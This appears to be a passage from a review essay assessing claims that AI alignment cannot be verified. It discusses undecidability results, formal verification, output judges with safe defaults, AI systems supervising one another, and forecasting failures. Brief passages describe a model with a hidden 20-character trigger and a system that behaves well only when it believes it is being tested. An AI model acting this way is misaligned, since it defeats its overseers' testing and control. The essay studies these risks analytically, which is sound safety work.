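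Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the theorem about all programs proves little, and offer an argument about individual systems instead. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain what it will conclude before it deliberates. If a simple method could predict whether the system would behave safely, the system could apply that method to itself and learn its conclusion early. They conclude that no such method exists. But a safety forecast may reveal very little about the deliberation. A chess program can be certain that its next move will be legal before it has considered any moves. The argument has some force against a method that claims to predict safety by working out what the system will conclude, since that may take as much computation as the deliberation.

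### Incompleteness and competing agents

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* that full alignment is mathematically impossible. They start from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In their view, an AI with general abilities will encounter such statements and have to rely on heuristics, so nobody can fully predict or control it, and any system of rules imposed from outside would also be incomplete.

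Incompleteness does not have this consequence for every rule. A designer can build an AI that declines to act on any statement it cannot prove, and can prove that it will decline. The published version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), adds a proof from the halting problem. Its *Supplementary Information* describes an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and gives stable answers only if that program halts. Nobody has a general method for deciding whether agents of this type will give stable answers. The text then extends the conclusion to any agent based on a language model, which doesn't follow, because the behaviour of most such agents does not depend on whether an arbitrary program halts.

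Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider misalignment inevitable, so they recommend a variety of competing AIs to keep one another in check. They note that if the agents are independent, the probability that all of them become harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. With ten agents that each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the probability that all of them do is one in ten billion. But the probability that at least one does is 65%, so the proposal depends on the other agents being able to stop any that become harmful. AIs trained on similar data may also fail together.

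### The 2026 unverifiability results

Two papers from 2026 try to show that verification cannot be achieved even with more modest aims. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a test of alignment can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: it never passes a misaligned system, it never fails an aligned one, and it finishes in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

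Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no method can do this quickly for every network. Agarwal acknowledges that this is the relevant limit for today's language models. They have fixed context windows and finite precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

The other part concerns evidence, because a fast test can examine only finitely many inputs, and two systems that agree on all of them may differ elsewhere. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 for every number between 0 and 1 that is above its threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. A single query at 0.05 distinguishes the two, which weakens the example. Agarwal's lower bound on missed cases depends on choosing the alignment standard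 after the verifier has chosen its queries. A verifier that can read the system's parameters could look up the threshold without any queries.

Agarwal's experiment shows the value of examining a network's internals. It tested a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, that was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The verifier calculated the range of values each layer could produce, which let it cover infinitely many inputs at once. It certified up to 49% of the region, but from 64% upwards its estimates were too loose. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere, in which case the verifier was right not to certify the whole region.

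The argument from evidence is much stronger against testing a model from outside. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains one particular string of 20 characters. With 100 possible characters, there are $10^{40}$ strings of that length, so trial and error is unlikely to find the one that triggers the bad behaviour.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to AI systems that modify themselves. For a wide class of rules that turn each version of a program into the next, no algorithm can decide for every starting program whether the next version will keep a given safety property. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe under such a rule. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

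This conclusion is too strong for systems that accept only certain changes. Suppose an AI can rewrite everything except a filter that blocks one category of output. Its behaviour may keep changing, but the designers can prove once that it will never produce that category. Gumbau Mezquita grants that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though it reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. An AI could also attach a proof of safety to each change, but it would have to reject safe changes whose proofs were too long.

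Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, since an adequate supervisor would be just as hard to verify. This objection is serious if the supervisor has to work out the other system's behaviour by itself, but the supervisor can instead require a proof. Finding a proof may take great ability, but a short, simple program can check one mechanically, even if the system that wrote the proof is far more capable than anyone who relies on it.

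### From undecidable to expensive

Real computers have finite memory, so questions about them are decidable in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, observe that a network with an input of $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible inputs, and that someone could check them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{120}$ possible 24-token prompts, which equals Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang.

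Gumbau Mezquita accepts that any one finite system is decidable, but replies that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems. That is true, but developers don't need such an algorithm if they know which system they are going to run. For a single large system, the computation required in the worst case matters more, and it can still be prohibitive. But worst-case results don't show how hard a particular system is to check, especially one designed to be easy to check.

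A time limit can also make prediction easier. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that safety over an unlimited future is undecidable, but that a randomized algorithm can efficiently check it over a fixed number of steps. The check doesn't cover what happens afterwards, so developers would have to repeat it or stop the system when the period ends.

### What formal verification can prove

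Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets an exact specification on every input the proof covers. A proof about ordinary software might show that no input up to a set size can make a program crash with a memory error. Verification can be extremely slow, and took 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the use of formal verification in train scheduling, and Agarwal considers it practical for neural networks of moderate size, such as those in embedded controllers.

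Rice's theorem doesn't conflict with proofs about software behaviour, because each proof concerns a chosen program. If a bug makes the proof impossible, engineers can fix the bug and try again. Verified systems such as seL4 are strong evidence that undecidability doesn't rule out useful proofs about complicated software.

Proofs that software is memory-safe are weak evidence that anyone could prove an AI harmless. A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only the memory it is entitled to use, which is an exact definition that refers to nothing outside the computer. Harm depends on what happens in the world after the program produces output. The same information about a drug's lethal dose could help a nurse prevent an accident or help a murderer. A proof of harmlessness would need a formal account of which effects count as harm, and a model of the world accurate enough to show which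 outputs cause them. Chaos and people's reactions limit how accurate any such model can be, and a proof based on a wrong model would guarantee nothing about the real world.

A trained network is also harder to verify than ordinary software. Programmers divide a program into functions with known purposes, and a proof can deal with them one at a time. A large network has billions of parameters, which usually aren't divided into parts with known purposes. Developers can more easily verify the ordinary software around the network, such as the code that controls which files an AI agent can open. A proof that an agent cannot open a certain file holds however clever the agent is, provided the hardware works as specified and the agent has no way around the software.

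### Building an AI that always stops

Because verifying an arbitrary AI is undecidable, Melo and colleagues propose building AIs from parts and operations that have already been proven safe. If combining two safe parts in an approved way always gives a safe result, designers can produce an unlimited number of safe systems without testing each one from scratch.

Melo and colleagues want every AI system to be certain to halt. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, because it takes a fixed number of steps. A language model that generates text until it produces an end marker might continue forever, so developers impose a maximum length. If someone then runs the model in a loop to make an agent, halting is no longer guaranteed. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

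Once a system is certain to halt, a second program can judge its output. If the judge rejects an answer, the system returns a harmless default instead. The combined system then meets the judge's standard on every input, whatever the network does. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty remains writing a judge that captures human values. A judge that checks one output at a time could also approve a hundred steps that are individually harmless but dangerous together. The default must be safe too, and stopping is unsafe when an agent is landing an aircraft.

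### Forecasting where a system will fail

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examines how well people can forecast when an AI system will work, instead of trying to prove that it always will. People forecast what the paper calls a validity indicator, such as whether an answer will be correct or a car will arrive safely, and do not have to predict the answer or the route.

The paper measures unpredictability relative to a set of forecasters $\mathcal{F}_b$ with a limited budget $b$ of data, memory or computation:

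$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p, v)\big].$$

Here $v$ is what happens, $\hat p$ is the forecast, and $S$ is a penalty for inaccuracy, such as squared error. The measure is the average penalty of the best forecaster the budget allows. An AI that is unpredictable to someone with a simple formula can therefore be predictable to someone with a large model and years of records.

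The paper compares self-driving cars that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. In a simplified version, one car always fails on winding roads and always succeeds elsewhere. A forecaster who can see the map has an average squared error of zero. Another car fails at random on every kind of road, so the best forecast for each journey is 62.5%, and the average squared error is $0.625 \times 0.375 = 0.234$. Although both cars fail equally often, the owner of the first can avoid every failure by staying off winding roads. A system's validity envelope is the set of conditions under which forecasters reliably expect it to work. Developers have to weigh predictability against performance, since a car that always crashes is predictable but not useful.

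Forecasts of an AI system's behaviour can come from people, from a separate model trained on past results, or from the AI itself, though language models tend to be overconfident about their own success. A separate model can use information the AI lacks, such as whether more capable systems failed at the same task. It can also check an output before anyone uses it, which is easier than predicting the result.

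This approach is more practical than full verification for current AI, but it depends on future cases resembling past ones. A system that behaved well only when it believed it was being tested would produce misleading records. Even without deception, tests can miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs in one use in a million, 100,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it, and a billion uses will produce about a thousand failures. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a related result about large task spaces and recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where safety matters most. For example, 100,000 varied requests about weapons are far more useful than 100,000 ordinary ones for finding out whether a model will help someone build a weapon.
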